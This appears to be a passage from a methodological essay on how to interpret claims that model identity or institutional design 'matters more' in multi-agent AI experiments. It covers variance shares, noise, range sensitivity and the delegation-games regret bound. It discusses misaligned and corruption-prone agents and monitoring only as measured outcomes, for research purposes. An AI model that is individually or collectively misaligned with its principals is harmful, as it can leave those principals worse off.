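When a factor such as a payoff or penalty has ordered levels, the experimenter can drop the highest and lowest levels to see whether the ranking depends on the extremes. She can also move a range of constant width along the scale. Neither test requires new runs if she sampled enough levels.

Widening a range requires new runs, but a few can be enough to expose a problem. With two factors, a researcher can start with the four corners of a somewhat larger region. Before running them, she should write down what the current results predict for each corner. If the predictions are badly wrong, the ranking may not hold even in that slightly larger region.

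She should also change something the experiment held fixed. Fei and colleagues did this by repeating all 24 combinations on ClaweBench, a set of 104 longer tasks. The gaps between the best and worst designs shrank to between 8 and 12 points. By the calculation used above, the model accounts for 94.1% of the variance, the design for 4.6% and the interaction for 1.3%. The model still has the largest share if we drop any one model, although without Gemini its lead narrows to 51% against 36%.

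The choice of model explains the largest share of variance on both benchmarks when all three models are included, but a different model does best on each. Kimi had the lowest average on PinchBench and the highest on ClaweBench. If we pool the two benchmarks with equal weight, the main effect of the model accounts for only 14% of the variance, while the interaction between model and benchmark accounts for 43%. Knowing that the model matters more would then give a designer almost no help in choosing one.

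### Separating noise from the effects

Replicate noise doesn't shrink all the estimated shares equally when the experimenter calculates them from cell averages. It adds variance to every term, and adds more to factors with more levels. In a balanced design with N cells, r runs in each and a noise variance of σ², noise adds on average

σ²(k − 1) / (N·r)

to the main-effect variance of a factor with k levels.

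Each PinchBench cell has one run, so the noise can't be measured, but it has an upper limit. A score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If the 23 tasks vary independently from run to run, their average has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√23, or about 10.4 percentage points. Noise at that maximum would contribute about 9 of the 322 squared points of variance observed for the model, 32 of the 78 for the design and 63 of the 232 for the interaction. Noise could therefore account for up to about two-fifths of the apparent main effect of design, but only about a quarter of the interaction.

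If there are several runs per cell, the experimenter can estimate σ² and subtract its contribution. To get an approximate 95% interval, she can resample the runs with replacement within each cell, recalculate the shares, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results. She should calculate an interval for the difference between the two shares as well as for each share. Hart and Gremaud warn that two factors can each have a wide interval while their relative importance hardly changes, so overlapping intervals don't show that the ranking is uncertain.

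In a design with two factors at two levels, the ranking often depends on just two cells. In the worked example from the first section, objectives had an effect of 40 points and structure 30. Aligned agents under strong rules and misaligned agents under weak rules contribute equally to both effects. The 10-point difference comes entirely from the other two cells, where aligned agents under weak rules cooperated 70% of the time and misaligned agents under strong rules 60%. If single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, five runs per cell give an approximate 95% interval of −2.4 to 22.4 for this difference, and ten runs give 1.2 to 18.8. Extra runs to confirm the ranking are therefore best placed in these two cells.

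These intervals cover only the noise, not a ranking's dependence on a level such as Kimi.

### Mapping which factor leads

The experimenter can go beyond testing a few alternative ranges and work out which factor leads for every combination of ranges. For the earlier product model, Y = d·t, she can do this exactly, because the factor with the larger relative spread leads. If she samples misalignment, d, evenly over a range of width w centred on m, and temptation, t, evenly over a range of width v centred on c, misalignment leads when

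w/m > v/c.

Suppose w is 0.2 and temptation runs from 0 to 1, so that v/c is 2. Misalignment leads only if m is below 0.1. But a window of width 0.2 centred below 0.1 would include negative values, which the scale doesn't allow. Misalignment can therefore tie, when d runs from 0 to 0.2, but it can never lead.

The cause is the range of temptation. For a factor that can't be negative, the ratio of width to centre is at most 2, and it reaches 2 whenever the range starts at zero. By including games with no temptation at all, the experimenter has guaranteed that temptation will at least tie. Raising the lower end of its range gives a different map:

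| Range of t | Misalignment leads when m is below | Portion of possible d windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | None |
| 0.25 to 1 | 0.17 | 8% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.70 | 75% |

A real experiment has no formula for the variance shares, but its grid of results can show roughly how they change with the ranges sampled. A factor with five ordered levels has ten ranges of neighbouring levels that contain at least two levels. Two such factors give 100 combinations of ranges, and the experimenter can calculate the shares in each without running anything new. She might then report, for example, that one factor leads in 97 combinations and that the other three all include the weakest penalties.

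### What an experiment can support

Once she has done these tests, the experimenter can decide which kind of claim her results support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A factor has a certain share of the variance in this experiment | The levels, their weights, the terms in the denominator and an interval |
| A named change has a certain effect from a named baseline | Repeated runs before and after the change, with everything else fixed |
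| One factor has larger effects than another across a region | The smallest effect of one exceeds the largest effect of the other throughout the region |
| Two factors are additive across a region | Every cell, including the corners, lies within a stated distance of the additive prediction |
| A condition is necessary or sufficient | Every relevant combination of conditions, or a proof |
| A factor has a certain share of the variance among real deployments | How often each combination occurs in use, and the outcome for each |

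A variance share is the easiest of these to support, but readers need all the details in the first row to interpret it. For example, the 97% for governing policy in *Dynamic Governance* meant something different once its denominator was clear.

ClaweBench gives an example of an ordering across a region. Replacing Gemini with either of the other models raises the score by at least 22.2 points under all eight designs, while no change of design moves any model's score by more than 11.9 points. Replacing Gemini therefore had a larger effect than any change of design in the experiment, whatever the starting point. This isn't true of every change of model, since switching from MiniMax to Kimi adds only 2.3 points when each works alone.

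Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2018), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, propose a similar rule for variance shares when an analyst can't settle on one set of weights. A factor ranks first only if its smallest share under any plausible weighting exceeds every other factor's largest share. The rule is strict. A factor with shares of 55% and 40% under two weightings does not rank first if its rival has 45% and 10%, because 40% is less than 45%. The experimenter can still say that the factor led under every weighting she tried.

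The direction of an effect is easier to establish than its rank. If more monitoring doesn't increase the failure rate at any level of the other factors, it doesn't increase the average failure rate either, however those levels are weighted. But monitoring's rank among the factors can still change with the weights.

A small interaction share doesn't establish additivity. On ClaweBench the interaction accounts for only 1.3% of the variance, but the US federal design was the worst for MiniMax and the third best for Kimi. An additive model predicts a score of 47.4% for Kimi under that design, but the actual score was 51.5%. This 4.1-point error is nearly as large as the best design's average advantage of 4.8 points. The interaction looks negligible only because the differences between models are so large. An experimenter who wants to claim additivity should first decide how large an error would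 affect the decision, then show that the error in every cell is smaller.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Some claims about objectives and structure don't need a ranking at all. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study games in which each person, or principal, hands all decisions to one AI agent. They measure four things on scales from 0 to 1:

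- individual alignment: how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's
- individual capability: how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do
- collective alignment: how closely the agents' preferences match each other
- collective capability: how far the agents avoid the losses that selfish play would cause

Perfect individual alignment and capability can provably still lead to a terrible outcome. Suppose, for example, that two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agents want exactly what their principals want and pursue it without mistakes, both will defect, and each principal will get 1 instead of 99.

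Adding nearly perfect collective alignment doesn't solve the problem. In one game, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 1,000. If they name the same number, they each receive it. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, but the agent that named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their interests are almost identical because the bonus is tiny compared with the number. Yet each does better by naming a number just below the other's, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

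Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. Let regret be the best average welfare the principals could have had, minus what they got. For n principals,

regret ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R.

The first term covers individual misalignment. IAᵢ is the alignment of agent i, m̂ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how distances between preferences are measured. In the brackets, w⋆ is the best average welfare the agents could achieve for themselves, w₀ is what they get in their worst equilibrium if they make no mistakes, and w_ε is what they get in the worst case with the mistakes their individual capabilities allow. CC is collective capability, and r* converts the agents' welfare into the principals'. R is a remainder that arises when the agents' preferences conflict and their cooperation gives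 some principals too much weight. If the weights are right, perfect individual alignment and perfect individual and collective capabilities make every term zero.

These conditions are sufficient together, but none is sufficient alone. They are necessary only for a guarantee, since badly aligned agents may still do well by luck or because the game is easy. The theorem also doesn't imply a ranking of the conditions, because the size of each term depends on the game. If selfish play already produces the best outcome, w⋆ equals w₀, and a lack of collective capability doesn't make the outcome worse.

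Sourbut and colleagues make one ranking, using randomly generated games with about ten possible outcomes. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. They report that alignment mattered more than capabilities "in this example", which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. This is a good way to word a local result because it includes where the ranking came from and why it might change.

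An experimenter who can't prove a theorem has to test every combination of the conditions. One counterexample refutes a claim of necessity or sufficiency, but finding none is weak evidence for the claim if each combination is run only a few times. If a combination has no failures in ten runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence limit). With no failures in 300 runs, the limit falls to about 1%.

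### Rewriting two dominance claims

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's claim that governance structure drives corruption more strongly than model identity could become:

Two models, gpt-5-mini and claude-4-5-sonnet, were tested under three governance templates. With all combinations weighted equally, the template accounted for about 73% of the variance between failure rates and the model for about 13%. When the two smallest Qwen models were added, the model accounted for more of the variance than the template. Most combinations had ten runs.

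This version leaves out the advice about what alignment research should target, since the experiment didn't measure effort.

Han and colleagues' claim that "model individuality dominates the game" could become:

> Across five commercial models, five prompt languages and ten scalings of one prisoner's dilemma, model identity accounted for 45% of the variance between cell averages and payoff scale for 6%. The averages combine cooperative and selfish personas. We did not test games with different incentives.

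### Whether conditional claims can guide policy

A policymaker might object that these versions are too weak to use. She has to decide whether to fund better training or better rules, and she can't decide knowing only that the answer depends on the models and the task.

However, conditional claims can lead to much better decisions. If the policymaker had to choose one design for every model on PinchBench, she would choose Edo, which has the highest average at 61.2%. Choosing by model, she would use Tang for MiniMax, Mongol for Kimi and Edo for Gemini, which would raise the average to 81.1%. Single runs probably exaggerate this gain, because the winning designs may have been lucky, but part of it has a plausible explanation. When Kimi ran the Tang design, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps, whereas MiniMax could get plans approved by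 the same reviewer.

The conditions stated with a ranking have to include the task as well as the model. On ClaweBench, the three designs chosen from PinchBench average 37.7%, barely better than the single agent's 37.4%, while the Qin-Han design averages 43.4%.

The objection is stronger for a regulator, who may have to write one rule for models and tasks she can't observe. She can look for an option that does well in every tested condition. Qin-Han, for example, was among the three best designs for every model on both benchmarks and always beat the single agent. Someone who noticed this after seeing the results should test it on new models and tasks before relying on it, but a regulator needs this kind of finding to write a general rule, and she can use it without deciding whether models or institutions matter more.

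If no option does well under all conditions, the regulator has to find out which conditions are common or make the rule depend on them. Leaving the conditions out of the claim would make the decision look easier, but the rule would still fail wherever they didn't hold.

### A checklist for readers

A reader who finds a dominance claim in a paper can ask:

- Did the experiment vary both factors and measure the same outcome for both?
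- Which levels did it include, how were they weighted, and why?
- Does "matters more" refer to variance shares, to particular changes or to the return on effort?
- If it refers to variance shares, what does the denominator leave out?
- How large is the interaction, and could it reverse the better choice?
- Does the ranking change when any one level is removed or given a different weight?
- Is the difference between the factors large compared with the replicate noise?
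- Does the recommendation apply to models, rules or tasks that nobody tested?
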